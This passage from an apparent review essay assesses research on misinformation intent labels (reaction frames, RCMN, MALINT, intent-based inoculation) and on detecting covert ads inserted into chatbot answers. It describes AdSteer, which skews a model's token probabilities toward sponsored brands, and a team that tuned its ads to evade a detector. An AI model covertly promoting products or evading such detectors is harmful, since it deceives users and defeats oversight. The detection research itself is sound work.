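The dimension token indicates which of the six answers to produce, and the topic token indicates whether the topic is Covid or climate. During training, the token for reader action always comes before phrases like "buy a mask", so the model learns to follow it with something a reader might do. Changing only the dimension token makes the model produce a feeling or a true-or-false label for the same headline.

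Covid-BERT had the best score for telling real news from misinformation, an F1 of 85%, compared with 75% for the annotators. It is a classifier that other researchers had already trained on 160 million tweets about Covid, and it doesn't predict reactions. The best GPT-2 and T5 models, which do predict reactions, both scored about 81%, so Covid-BERT's score isn't evidence that reasoning about reactions helps to spot falsehoods.

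The labels also make the 85% hard to interpret. Many climate headlines were labeled with their outlet's rating, the shortcut that Da San Martino and colleagues had criticized. Most of the false Covid items were fact-checkers' summaries of claims, some of them translated, while the true ones were headlines from news outlets and health bodies. A classifier could do fairly well on the Covid items by recognizing how fact-checkers write.

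Gabriel and colleagues also tried using propaganda techniques to detect misinformation. They ran a detector built on the 2019 propaganda labels and counted every headline in which it found a technique as misinformation. Its F1 was 38.8%, compared with 38.6% for giving every headline the same label. On a small set of cancer headlines, its F1 was 62%. The researchers explain the weak overall result by saying that real news uses these techniques too, which fits the trouble technique labels have with honest warnings.

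The researchers used 100 cancer headlines to test whether the models could generalize to a new topic. GPT-2, trained only on Covid and climate headlines, scored 43.5%. Its score rose to 66% after further training with the most distinctive Covid and climate phrases blanked out, so it had apparently relied heavily on the vocabulary of those two topics. Training on 574 cancer headlines instead brought T5 to 86% and GPT-2 to 87%. With 100 test headlines, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

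T5 was better at predicting whether readers would believe a headline (85%) than whether it was true (81%), which makes sense if belief depends mostly on how a headline sounds. T5 scored only 31% at predicting, on a five-point scale, how likely an article was to spread.

The models' predictions of readers' feelings were hardly more specific than copied answers. Gabriel and colleagues compared the models with a program that found the most similar training headline and reused its answers. For reader perception, the copied answers shared more wording with the human answers than GPT-2's or T5's predictions did, although the models scored slightly better on a measure of meaning. The 19,897 training headlines have 38,172 distinct writer intents but only 2,609 distinct reader perceptions, so an answer like "feel worried" fits many of them.

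### The cat that broke curfew

Workers from the same pool rated the quality of the generated writer intents for 196 headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. The larger T5 model averaged 3.74, the smaller one 3.61 and GPT-2 3.46. These scores are decent, but nobody rated the generated feelings and actions this way.

One headline in the corpus reads "Thai police arrested a cat for disobeying the curfew order". The human annotation of the writer's intent is that governments are "ludicrous and obtuse". T5 produced "lockdowns are enforced in thailand", and GPT-2 produced "animals can be dangerous".

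T5's answer follows from the headline, since police who arrest cats over a curfew are enforcing it. But it misses the mockery, which is presumably why anyone would share the story. To get the joke, a reader has to know that arresting a cat is absurd and that someone who reports the police doing something absurd probably wants people to laugh at the police. Both models correctly labelled the headline as misinformation, so a detector can recognize that a headline is false and still fail to recognize its intended effect.

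Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether a generated intent helps people judge the news. Workers rated how trustworthy a headline seemed, read a generated sentence beginning "The writer is implying that", and rated the headline again. With sentences from the smaller T5 model, trust tended to shift towards real news and away from misinformation. The change in trust was correlated with the headline's true label (r = 0.24, p = 0.018), which accounted for about 6% of the variation in those changes.

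The other two models showed no such effect, with correlations of −0.03 and −0.04, even though the larger T5 had the best quality ratings. A strict correction for testing three models lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which the one observed effect just misses. Trust also fell for bad reasons. For one false headline about Covid infections in Wisconsin, GPT-2's version of the writer's intent mistakenly mentioned Florida. Trust in the headline went down, which counts as a success in this test. I would not base a warning label on this evidence.

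### What later models achieve

GPT-2 and T5 are small by current standards, and other researchers have since tested newer models on the same headlines. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, had models label a sample of 500 headlines without any training examples. The best model scored 77%, but GPT-4 scored only 27%. Giving the same answer every time would have scored about 33%, so GPT-4's low score was probably due to how it answered rather than a lack of knowledge. A RoBERTa model trained on the task scored 82%. Farr, Manzonelli and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Chain Ensembles for Scalable and Accurate Data Annotation*, got 79% from a small Llama model and 81% from a chain in which each model passed the headlines it labeled with the least confidence to the next.

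In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the 2023 test with 19 current language models (*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*). All scored between 79% and 84%, and with 500 headlines, most of the differences within that range could be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout, one of the weaker models, scored 81% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 82%, although they were more than 20 points apart on a task about persuasion in conversations.

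Such different models all perform about equally well, so the limit is probably in the data. A headline often doesn't contain enough information to show whether the story is true, and some of the labels are doubtful. Better models may not improve much on these results without looking things up.

Those scores are all for true-or-false judgments. The 2023 study also tested the harder task of writing out the writer's intent, and had an expert, a graduate student in public policy, rate the answers blind. Models from the GPT-3.5 period matched or beat the crowd workers' answers. That is a big change from "animals can be dangerous", but it also suggests that the crowd workers' answers are no longer a very useful standard for judging models.

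Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Social Story Frames*, extended the idea to stories people tell on Reddit, with ten dimensions that include the author's overall goal and the reader's feelings. They gave GPT-4o the story, the conversation around it and a summary of the community's norms, and trained a smaller model on its answers. Members of the public, asked to imagine themselves as readers from that community, found at least 94% of the inferences plausible and at least 78% likely. The surrounding conversation measurably changed the smaller model's answers. However, several incompatible aims can be plausible for the same story, and the researchers didn't ask the storytellers which one they had.

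### Perceived and actual intent

Gabriel and colleagues recorded perceived intent because the original writer's intent is hard to recover after many people have shared a headline on social media, and it is often unclear whether that writer knew the story was false. Gabriel's dissertation, *Socially Responsible and Factual Reasoning for Equitable AI Systems* (2023), adds that earlier theories of how people interpret each other assume a cooperative speaker and may not fit one who is malicious or misleading.

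The difficulty affects the likelihood term in Bayes' rule, which estimates how likely a writer with a given aim is to produce a given text. This estimate is fairly simple if the writer wants to be understood, because they will choose words that make their aim clear. A writer who wants to hide their aim will choose words that suggest a different one, and a reader who assumes cooperation will then infer the wrong aim with some confidence.

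Recording perceived intent avoids this problem but considerably weakens any test of intent. The corpus has no independent record of what a writer wanted, so it can't show whether the annotators guessed correctly. If they all mistook a satirist for a conspiracy theorist, a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. For many of the false Covid claims, the annotators read a fact-checker's summary, so they had to infer the writer's intent from words the writer hadn't chosen.

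The predicted reactions don't fill the gap either. Sometimes they do resemble the reaction the writer wanted. Gabriel's dissertation gives the example of a false claim that water boiled with garlic cures coronavirus, and we can infer that the writer wants people to drink garlic water. But annotators who are good at spotting misinformation often expect readers to feel suspicious or lied to, which is not what someone who invents a cure wants. The predicted reaction therefore differs most from the intended one when an attempt at manipulation is obvious enough to fail.

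One defense of the choice is that harm depends on what readers take from a headline, whatever the writer meant. That seems fair for a tool that predicts harm, but a test of whether software can infer aims needs texts whose producers' aims are on record, for example because a researcher assigned them.

### RCMN and the gap between two interpretations

What readers take from a text is more informative when compared with the facts. *RCMN* (Reader-Centric Misleadingness Understanding; Yi, August 2026) makes this comparison for public statements that fact-checkers have investigated.

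Yi's opening example is a post that uses accurate figures to compare poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Readers are likely to conclude that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the post leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes. Yi calls the gap between what a message encourages readers to infer and what the evidence supports *interpretive divergence*.

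RCMN describes each message along five dimensions:

- the misleading mechanism, which is fabrication, missing or wrong context, omission, misattribution, exaggeration or unsupported inference, unless the message isn't misleading;
- the likely reader interpretation;
- the evidence-warranted interpretation;
- emotional arousal, rated low, moderate or high;
- communicative intent, which is informative, persuasive or distortive.

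The dataset has 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025, nearly half of them from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the evidence from each fact-checker's article. A model then proposed labels, and people checked and corrected them. Of the messages with an identified mechanism, 25% relied on unsupported inference, 23% on exaggeration, 18% on omission and only 16% on fabrication, so checking whether each sentence is true would miss much of what misleads people.

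Yi then tested five recent models, giving them the claim and a short description of its context, but not the evidence. Depending on the model, 84% to 97% of the reader interpretations fully matched the reference in meaning, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. The context probably helped a lot. In Yi's sample input, a governor posts that credit card debt has passed $1 trillion, and the models could already read in the description that the governor was criticizing Biden's economic policies and connecting the debt to them.

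The models had more trouble identifying how a message misleads. Claude Fable 5 had an average F1 of 0.52 across the mechanisms, and the others had between 0.17 and 0.38. The models were also poor at recognizing messages that aren't misleading, partly because the dataset has only 63 of them. Claude Fable 5 had an F1 of 0.39 on these, and the rest were below 0.19. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at recognizing distortive intent, but it had also helped prepare the labels, which may have given it an advantage.

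### Does the gap test warrant?

In principle, interpretive divergence provides the comparison that technique labels lack. With the right evidence, it would distinguish a true fire warning from a false one, or a real midnight deadline from an invented one.

Yi's evidence that the gap works in practice is weaker. The two interpretations matched closely in all but one of the non-misleading cases and diverged more in the misleading ones. But the annotators used the same evidence to check the interpretations and to decide whether a message was misleading, so the two judgments were bound to agree to some extent. Yi also doesn't specify how wide a gap makes a message misleading.

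The result for intent is circular in a similar way. Annotators labelled 73% of the misleading messages as distortive and none of the others, and Yi suggests that distortive intent may be a strong indicator of misleadingness. But distortive communication is defined as steering readers toward an interpretation that the evidence doesn't adequately support, so an annotator has to find the message misleading before choosing the label. Someone who repeats a false statistic in good faith may also leave the same gap between interpretation and evidence as a liar, and the text may give no way to tell them apart.

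The benchmark also leaves out the harder half of the comparison, because Yi asked the models for the likely reader interpretation but not for the one the evidence warrants. In the dataset, the warranted interpretation depends on articles that professional fact-checkers had already written. A detector for new messages would have to find and weigh the evidence itself. Current models with web search might do this quite well, but these results don't measure it.

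They also don't show how often such a detector would flag honest persuasion. Even if it made no mistakes on the 63 non-misleading messages, its true false-positive rate could be nearly 5%. Those messages had also all attracted a fact-checker's attention, so they are not very typical of charity appeals or public health campaigns.

Even with perfect evidence, the gap would test only beliefs. RCMN records how strongly a message stirs emotion, and 58% of the misleading messages were high in arousal, compared with 13% of the others. But it has no entry for how much emotion the facts would justify. A message about a real but tiny risk could leave readers with an accurate idea of the odds and still frighten them badly. The test would also miss pressure. The patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting the physician understands the situation perfectly, so the gap would be zero.

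## MALINT: labelling the aims behind disinformation

Gabriel and colleagues asked ordinary readers what a headline's writer seemed to imply. Fact-checkers go a step further when they ask what a false story is for. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, turned that judgment into labels. Their dataset, MALINT, has 1,600 English news articles from about 50 outlets. Annotators decided whether each article was credible or disinformation, and then labelled the disinformation with any of five malicious aims:

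- undermining the credibility of public institutions, for instance by accusing a government of using vaccines to control the population;
- changing political views, for instance by portraying mainstream politicians as traitors;
- undermining international organizations and alliances, for instance by portraying NATO as an aggressor that will drag peaceful states into war;
- promoting social stereotypes and antagonisms, for instance by portraying refugees as dangerous;
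- promoting anti-scientific views, for instance by claiming that medicine exists to make money and not to cure people.

These labels specify the aim, which a technique label such as "appeal to fear" leaves out, but none of them names a feeling. *MIPD* (Modzelewski, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Polish dataset of 15,356 articles, had nine aims, including "causing panic", which MALINT does not label. The best model on that dataset had an F1 of only 0.27 on panic, compared with 0.86 on denying scientific facts.

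MALINT also has no label for profit, although its definition of disinformation covers falsehoods spread to make money. The guidelines mention fake remedies under anti-scientific views, but someone who sells a fake cure wants to make a sale and may not care what the buyer thinks of science.

### How fact-checkers labelled the articles

The researchers chose eight topics, including migration, health and the war in Ukraine, from a report on disinformation in Europe and searched selected outlets for articles on them. Experts rated each outlet's reliability but hid the ratings from the annotators.

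A student and a supervisor labelled each article independently. The supervisor then compared their labels, discussed the differences with the student where necessary, and labelled the article a third time. A senior fact-checker could help with hard cases. If nobody could settle whether an article was credible, the researchers left it out of their experiments. By the end, supervisors agreed with each other on more than 95% of both kinds of label, but this agreement, like that for the propaganda corpus, was measured after discussion.

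In the first round, the two annotators agreed on 85.31% of the credibility labels and 65.19% of the intent labels. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement. About 36.5% of the articles were ultimately labelled disinformation, so two people who assigned credibility labels at random in that proportion would agree 54% of the time.

The 65% agreement on intent is harder to interpret because Modzelewski and colleagues don't specify how they calculated it. It is respectable if the annotators had to match on all five aims at once, since agreeing 92% of the time on each aim would produce about that figure (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66). It is poor if it averages agreement on each aim separately, because random labelling of the disinformation articles would produce about 54%. The guidelines describe intent as potentially the most subjective part of the work.

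The researchers also concede that an author's intention can usually only be presumed. For that reason, they counted misinformation, which people spread without knowing it is false, as disinformation. Annotators then had to name the author's malicious purpose, so a nurse who sincerely believes a rumour about vaccines could get the same label as a paid propagandist. The fact-checkers who labelled *MIPD* had kept honest mistakes in a separate category, which the researchers removed from the main dataset. MALINT's labels record perceived intent, as the reaction frames do, though its annotators are much better trained.

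### How well classifiers recover the aims

Modzelewski and colleagues trained seven small language models from the BERT family on 770 of the articles. They also prompted five larger models without training them: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All five were cheap or open, and fairly old by the time the paper came out in March 2026.

In the *binary* task, a model decides whether an article has one particular aim. The baseline is a logistic regression that uses only how often each word occurs. These are the results on 500 test articles:

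| Aim | Articles in MALINT | Best F1 | Best model | Word-count F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining public institutions | 321 | 0.702 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.581 |
| Undermining international organizations | 234 | 0.649 | DeBERTa V3 Large | 0.477 |
| Promoting antagonisms | 222 | 0.614 | BERT Base | 0.424 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.496 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.376 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.738 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 |

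The best language model for each aim beat the word counts by 0.12 to 0.19, but picking the best of twelve each time overstates the language models' advantage. In 17 of the 60 combinations of model and aim, the language model scored below the word counts. Llama did so on three of the five aims, although it was the best model on the other two. DeBERTa V3 Large was more consistent, but its lead over the word counts was under 0.09 on political views and anti-scientific views.

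Political views were the hardest aim to recognize, probably because they overlap with the other aims. An article that portrays the government as corrupt undermines an institution and also helps the opposition, so annotators had to decide whether the author cared about the election. Rarity can't fully explain the difficulty, since anti-scientific views are even rarer and had the best score. Anti-scientific articles have a more distinctive vocabulary.

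The small models read only the first 256 tokens of each article, roughly a fifth of the average length, but they still scored best on two aims and nearly best on a third. The opening of a news article shows its topic and often its slant, and these models may be using little else.

In the *multilabel* task, one model labels all five aims together. The fine-tuned small models did much better than the prompted ones. RoBERTa Base had the highest weighted F1, 0.821, compared with 0.570 for Llama, the best prompted model. Even the word-count baseline beat most of the prompted models. One handicap was the prompt, which told the prompted models to answer "No" unless they were fully sure, whereas the small models could learn from the labels how much evidence annotators required.

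It would be a mistake to set the 0.821 beside the binary scores and conclude that the models find five aims easier than one. Each binary score is for a single aim. The weighted F1 is an average in which common aims count for more:

weighted F1 = (n₁F₁ + n₂F₂ + … + n₅F₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

F₁ to F₅ are the scores for the five aims, and n₁ to n₅ are the numbers of articles with each aim. The training also differs, because the binary task uses a separate model for each aim.

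Averaging RoBERTa Base's five binary scores in this way, with the counts from the whole dataset, gives about 0.59, so the multilabel score of 0.82 is strangely high. Learning the aims together might help somewhat, since they often occur together. But an average can't be higher than its highest part, so at least one aim must have scored 0.821 or more in the multilabel task, well above anything in the table. Modzelewski and colleagues don't report the multilabel score for each aim or explain the difference.

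Random guessing scores about 0.20 on both tasks, which suggests that the scores were calculated the same way. Llama's average is also fairly similar on both, at 0.52 and 0.57. Only some of the fine-tuned models score much higher on one task than on the other. Until somebody reproduces the result, their large lead over prompted models is doubtful.

### Intent-based inoculation

The labels have another use besides training classifiers. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people can be vaccinated against persuasion. They first need a *threat*, which is a warning that someone will try to persuade them, and then a *refutational preemption*, which gives them arguments or tools to resist. Modzelewski and colleagues applied this to language models and called the method *intent-based inoculation*. It requires no training and works in two steps:

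1. The model receives an article and descriptions of the five aims. It answers yes or no for each aim and explains its answer.
2. The same model receives the article again, together with its own analysis and a warning that the text may hide malicious intent. It then decides whether the article is disinformation.

The researchers compared this with asking for the decision directly. For each test set, they made 15 comparisons, using the same five prompted models with three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to think step by step, and a longer prompt that called for several kinds of reasoning. Across five English datasets, the average F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, a gain of about six points. The researchers describe this as a 9% improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

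Averaging the 15 results for each dataset shows where the gain came from:

| Test set | Direct F1 | F1 with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| EUvsDisinfo: pro-Kremlin disinformation in six other languages | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| EUDisinfo: English texts from the same source | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| ISOT: real and fake news articles | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| CoAID: Covid news and posts | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MALINT | 0.82 | 0.86 |
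| ECTF: Covid tweets | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The method helped most with pro-Kremlin disinformation, which the list of aims fits well. Estonian had the largest gain of the six languages, from 0.716 to 0.892. The average F1 also rose from 0.789 to 0.849 on English articles published after the models' training data ended, so the gain there did not come simply from memorizing which stories were false.

Inoculation lowered F1 in 10 of the 15 comparisons on the Covid tweets. Modzelewski and colleagues attribute this to the limited context in short posts. That is plausible, but the aims may also fit these tweets badly. People shared many false claims about Covid because they were frightened or wanted to help, and a model looking for an attempt to undermine public institutions will not find one in a tweet that recommends garlic. On MALINT itself, GPT-4o mini with the longest prompt had the strongest direct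 result, 0.887, which fell to 0.877 with inoculation.

It is also unclear whether knowing the aim causes the improvement. The second step adds a warning as well as the analysis, and the researchers report no test of the warning alone. A warning could make a model more likely to flag any article, honest or not. If the model had been missing a lot of disinformation, its F1 would rise even though it also flagged more honest articles. The paper gives no false-positive rates for inoculation, so readers can't tell how much this happened.

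Modzelewski and colleagues checked whether the method works better when the model names the aim correctly. They scored disinformation detection on MALINT separately for articles where the model was right about a given aim and articles where it was wrong. Across 25 combinations of model and aim, F1 was higher when the model was right in 14, higher when it was wrong in 10, and tied in one. For the aim of undermining public institutions, for example, Llama's F1 was 0.836 when it was right and 0.941 when it was wrong.

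The researchers suggest that other aims the model got right could compensate. The comparison also has a statistical problem, because the two groups contain different articles. A model can miss an aim only in a disinformation article, so disinformation is probably more common in the "wrong" group, and that alone tends to raise F1. The comparison therefore offers little support for the claim that accurate aims help, though it doesn't show that they are useless.

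*PCoT* (2025), an earlier method by several of the same researchers, also has a model analyse a text before judging it, but for persuasion strategies instead of aims. It improved detection too, so perhaps any critical reading would be enough. One could test this by giving the model the warning without an analysis, or with an analysis of an unrelated article, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

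### Aim or falsehood?

MALINT's main limitation is that having a malicious aim is very nearly the same label as being disinformation. Modzelewski and colleagues assume that credible content has no malicious intent, so they label intent only in articles already labelled as disinformation, and every credible article counts as a "no" for all five aims. Almost every disinformation article has at least one aim, since 36.5% of all articles are disinformation and 36.1% have one or more aims.

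Suppose a newspaper accurately reports that a minister took bribes, and its editor hopes readers will stop trusting the ministry. Or suppose an editorial uses correct figures to argue for a change of government. Each has an aim that closely resembles one on MALINT's list, but MALINT would count both as free of it. One could reply that these aims aren't malicious. But if malice depends on the article being false or misleading, the intent label already contains a judgment about the facts, like Yi's "distortive" label, and a classifier can do well without recognizing any aim.

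Suppose a program identifies disinformation perfectly but cannot distinguish between aims, so it assigns all five to every disinformation article. On undermining public institutions, it would be right for 321 of 584 articles and miss none, which gives an F1 of 0.71. On changing political views, its F1 would be 0.50. The best real classifiers scored 0.70 and 0.50 on these two aims.

The comparison is a bit harsh, since no actual detector is perfect. And on anti-scientific views the same program would score 0.42, far below the best classifier's 0.74, so that classifier must have learned something besides falsehood.

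The classifier may have learned to recognise topics instead of aims. An article about vaccines is much more likely to promote anti-scientific views than one about NATO, and several of the eight topics, such as "institutional and media distrust", come close to naming an aim. *MIPD* argues that aims aren't specific to topics, because most aims occur under several, but a strong correlation between topic and aim is enough for a classifier to score well.

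A classifier can also use the outlet to tell real articles from fake ones. In ISOT, one of the test sets for inoculation, all the real articles come from Reuters and the fake ones come from other publishers. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained classifiers on this dataset to find out what they learn. One that saw only each article's subject label had a perfect F1, because real and fake articles never share a subject label.

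A small language model using the articles' text also scored nearly perfectly until Verma tested it on topics it hadn't trained on. Its average precision (a score for how well it ranks fake articles above real ones) then fell by almost 13 points. On a separate set of short political claims, all the classifiers trained on ISOT had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5. MALINT should be less vulnerable because people judged each article individually and its credible articles come from many outlets, but its classifiers have not been tested in the same ways.

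The easiest control would use the labels MALINT already has. Researchers could score the classifiers on disinformation articles alone, so that detecting falsehood no longer helps, and check whether they beat the program that always answers "yes". They could also keep some outlets and topics out of the training data, and measure how well outlet and topic alone predict the aims.

To separate aim from falsehood completely, annotators would also have to label aims in credible articles, ideally without knowing which articles were false. Researchers could then match true and false articles on the same topic, with and without a given aim. A detector of aims should flag an accurate attack on NATO's credibility as readily as a false one, and should not flag a false story about NATO that has some other purpose. A detector of falsehood would miss the accurate attack and flag the false story. Keeping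 annotators unaware of which articles are false would be difficult, since fact-checkers tend to know the facts.

One way around this is to assign the aims in advance. *Seeing Through Deception* (2025) presents 12,000 image-caption pairs based on trustworthy news articles. The researchers simulated news creators, specified the influence each one wanted and how they would pursue it, and generated both misleading and honest examples. The 14 models they tested, which can read text and images, struggled to infer intent and often relied on superficial cues such as a polished style. The aims of simulated creators may be easier or harder to infer than those of real ones.

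## Covert advertising in chatbot answers

With MALINT, annotators had to presume what an author wanted. Advertising allows a cleaner test, because researchers can tell a language model to insert an advertisement into an ordinary answer. They then know which sentence is meant to sell something and can compare the answer with the same answer without it. The intended reaction is a purchase, or at least a better opinion of the brand.

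Companies have an obvious motive to advertise covertly in chatbot answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that people choosing an e-book picked a sponsored one 61.2% of the time when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 22.4% on an ordinary search page. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, cite several announcements: Perplexity was experimenting with advertising in 2024, Google expanded ads in its AI search features in 2025, and OpenAI published its approach to advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026. They write that nobody had yet put ads into the text of the answers themselves at that point.

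### Pairs with and without an advertisement

Native advertising imitates the material around it. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024) studies such ads in chatbot answers. The researchers sent 4,868 search queries on ten commercial topics to YouChat and Microsoft Copilot, two chatbots that search the web, and kept 11,303 answers. With GPT-4's help, they listed 100 products and brands for each topic, along with the qualities to praise. GPT-4 then inserted an ad for a suitable product into each answer. The researchers discarded any result in which more than one sentence had changed, which left 6,041 answers with an ad.

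Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, the website of a competition that used this dataset, shows an answer to the query "union bank online account". The answer explains how to open an account, but one sentence recommends the bank's home loans for "some of the most favorable rates in the market". The dataset doesn't record whether the rates are favorable, so a detector trained on it can learn to recognize selling but not to judge whether the claims are justified.

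Schmidt and colleagues trained two small language models, MiniLM and MPNet, on pairs of neighbouring sentences. Each pair that included a sentence with an ad had a counterpart with the original sentence in the same place. Both versions had the same topic, so the models could not use topic as a shortcut, as MALINT's classifiers could.

MPNet had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 on a test set of products that had not appeared in training. When the researchers held out a whole topic, its precision fell to 0.84 at worst, on vacations, while its recall stayed at 0.93 or higher. GPT-4, which they prompted but did not train, had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.77.

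Three annotators reviewed 50 of GPT-4's false alarms, and in 26 of them at least two annotators also thought the answer contained advertising. Chatbots sometimes copy the tone of the company websites they find, so some answers sounded like ads before anyone had inserted one.

The high scores are partly due to GPT-4's repetitive wording. It introduced 399 of the ads with "for those who". *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, reports that a simple classifier reached about 98% accuracy on this data and suggests that the inserted ads follow patterns that are easy to detect.

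### New products, models and styles

The 2025 competition showed how much the detectors depended on those patterns. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin et al., 2025) describes a new test set of 6,748 answers, 2,055 of them with ads. The organizers took the products from real search advertisements and had several language models write the ads. The competing teams could train only on the 2024 dataset and data they made themselves.

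The best detector, a DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.77. The next two scored 0.64 because they found fewer than half the ads, though they were almost always right when they flagged one. MiniLM's precision fell from 0.99 on the 2024 data to 0.73, and its recall fell from 0.91 to 0.48. Its F1 of 0.58 is not far above the 0.47 that flagging every answer would get.

A detector that the organizers trained on the new data had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98, so the new ads weren't intrinsically harder to find. The older detectors failed because these ads differed from the ones they had been trained on. The organizers simultaneously changed the queries, the products and the models that wrote the ads, so the scores don't show which change caused the failure.

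Teams could also compete at hiding ads. The most successful entry got 28% of its ads past the organizers' detector. TeamCMU generated several versions of each ad and kept the one that its own detector was least likely to flag. That detector later caught 23% of TeamCMU's ads but 66% of other teams' ads, so an advertiser with access to a detector can apparently learn to evade it.

Heineking and colleagues separated some of these changes. They kept the query, the original answer and the product fixed, and varied the ad's style and the model that wrote it. An ad could be overt or covert, and its appeal could be emotional or rational. For covert-rational ads, the prompt asked for a short, subtle promotion that gives reasons, and it banned openings such as "for those" and "consider". The newer writing models included GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives each detector's recall:

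| Detector | Original ads | Newer writing models | Covert-rational style | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.914 | 0.721 | 0.461 | 0.430 |
| MiniLM | 0.938 | 0.871 | 0.709 | 0.627 |
| MPNet | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.651 | 0.592 |
| ModernBERT | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.989 |

The random forest combines many decision trees, and its only input is which words occur in a sentence. It is light enough to run on a phone, but it lost more than half its recall. For MiniLM and MPNet, the change of style hurt performance much more than the change of model did.

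ModernBERT's performance hardly dropped. It labels each token as part of an ad or not and can use the whole answer, whereas MiniLM and MPNet process two sentences at a time. It was less reliable at marking exactly where the product, the advertiser and the rest of the ad begin and end, with an F1 of 0.80 on the original ads and 0.69 when both style and models changed. An ad blocker needs those boundaries to avoid deleting useful text along with the ad.

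Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* added two tasks to ad detection. Teams had to mark the ad's exact position and then rewrite the answer without it. Touché held the workshop for this round in Jena in September 2026.

### Selling, praise or a change of writer

Most of the detectors caught some styles of ad more easily than others, even though all four styles had the same purpose. A detector that picked up on the aim of selling should detect all four about equally well. Heineking and colleagues compared matched sets of ads, and the overt ones were significantly easier to detect in 26 of 28 comparisons. Emotional ads were easier to detect than rational ones in 20 of 28, possibly because stirring up a feeling takes extra vocabulary.

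The detectors' mistakes also suggest that they respond more to enthusiasm than to brand names. Kiesel and colleagues found that the organizers' detector wrongly flagged answers for using the verb "consider", for very positive vocabulary, and most often for bold type or headings. In Schmidt and colleagues' test, MiniLM flagged an answer about women's shorts with no brand name but a promise of something for everyone.

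ModernBERT must be detecting more than favourable mentions of brands. Most of the queries are commercial, so many of the ad-free answers also recommend products. In one example from the 2026 competition, a user asks for a cheap cold-brew coffee maker. The chatbot suggests three, and calls one by OXO "a great choice for those with limited space". An inserted passage then promotes a bottle for cold-brewing tea, and only that passage counts as an ad. Yet ModernBERT's precision implies that it wrongly flagged about ten of the 4,316 ad-free answers, or 0.2%.

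The detector may still have learned to recognize something other than selling. In every positive example, a language model had added text to an answer that another system had already finished, while the ad-free answers had no such additions. A detector could therefore succeed by detecting a change of writer or a sudden change of topic, such as from coffee to tea. This could also explain why Schmidt and colleagues' detectors tended to miss ads closely related to the query, such as one for PNC Virtual Wallet in an answer about PNC's online banking.

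A fair test would have the same models insert sentences that aren't meant to sell anything, such as a safety tip or a recommendation made purely for the user's benefit. If ModernBERT flagged those as well, it would be detecting insertions in general. TeamCMU partly addressed this by training its detector on purely informative passages about real products, but Heineking and colleagues' ad-free answers contain no insertions.

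A sincere recommendation can have the same wording as an ad, and a program given only the text would have to give both the same score. If OXO had paid for its mention, for example, the sentence about limited space could be identical. Human annotators also face this problem. The guidelines for *CHASM* (2026), a dataset of covert ads on Chinese social media, warn them not to mistake people's ordinary posts about their lives for advertising, and tell them to examine the images and comments as well as the text. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which covers commercial manipulation as one of ten hidden intentions, instructs a language-model judge to treat the recommendation of a single product as a possible sign of it, though a knowledgeable friend might also recommend just one.

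Advertisers could also avoid the change of writer. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, published in November, describe a method that promotes a brand while the model is writing its answer. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one. AdSteer raises the probability of the tokens that would continue a sponsored name:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^b

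Here b is the strength of the push, which a small trained component sets at each step. With b = 2, for example, a token's probability would rise from 5% to about 28%. The system acts only after the model has produced the first two tokens of the name unaided, and its training penalizes large departures from what the model would otherwise have written.

When advertising works by skewing a model's probabilities, there is no boundary between an original answer and an ad, and the praise may be the model's own. Heineking and colleagues tested only ads that a model had added to finished answers, and they list answers with skewed probabilities as future work. ModernBERT's score of 0.989 may therefore be little indication of how well it detects this kind of advertising.

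### Promotion by omission

A company can also promote its product by having the chatbot leave out competitors. The answer may be accurate, useful and free of praise, so a detector of sales language would miss it. Propaganda researchers excluded card stacking from their labels for a similar reason.

Omissions can become detectable over many answers. If an honest assistant mentions a product in half its answers to a question, it would leave the product out of ten answers in a row only about once in a thousand times. But someone has to suspect that the product is missing and know how often it should appear.

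*A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a December 2025 post on the Rosmine ML Blog, proposes a way to find the missing item without knowing it in advance. It adapts *contrastive decoding*, a technique that originally improved a model's writing by steering it away from what a weaker model would write. The new version compares a normal model with a suspect one and gives each possible continuation of an answer a score:

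score = log P(continuation | normal model) − log P(continuation | suspect model)

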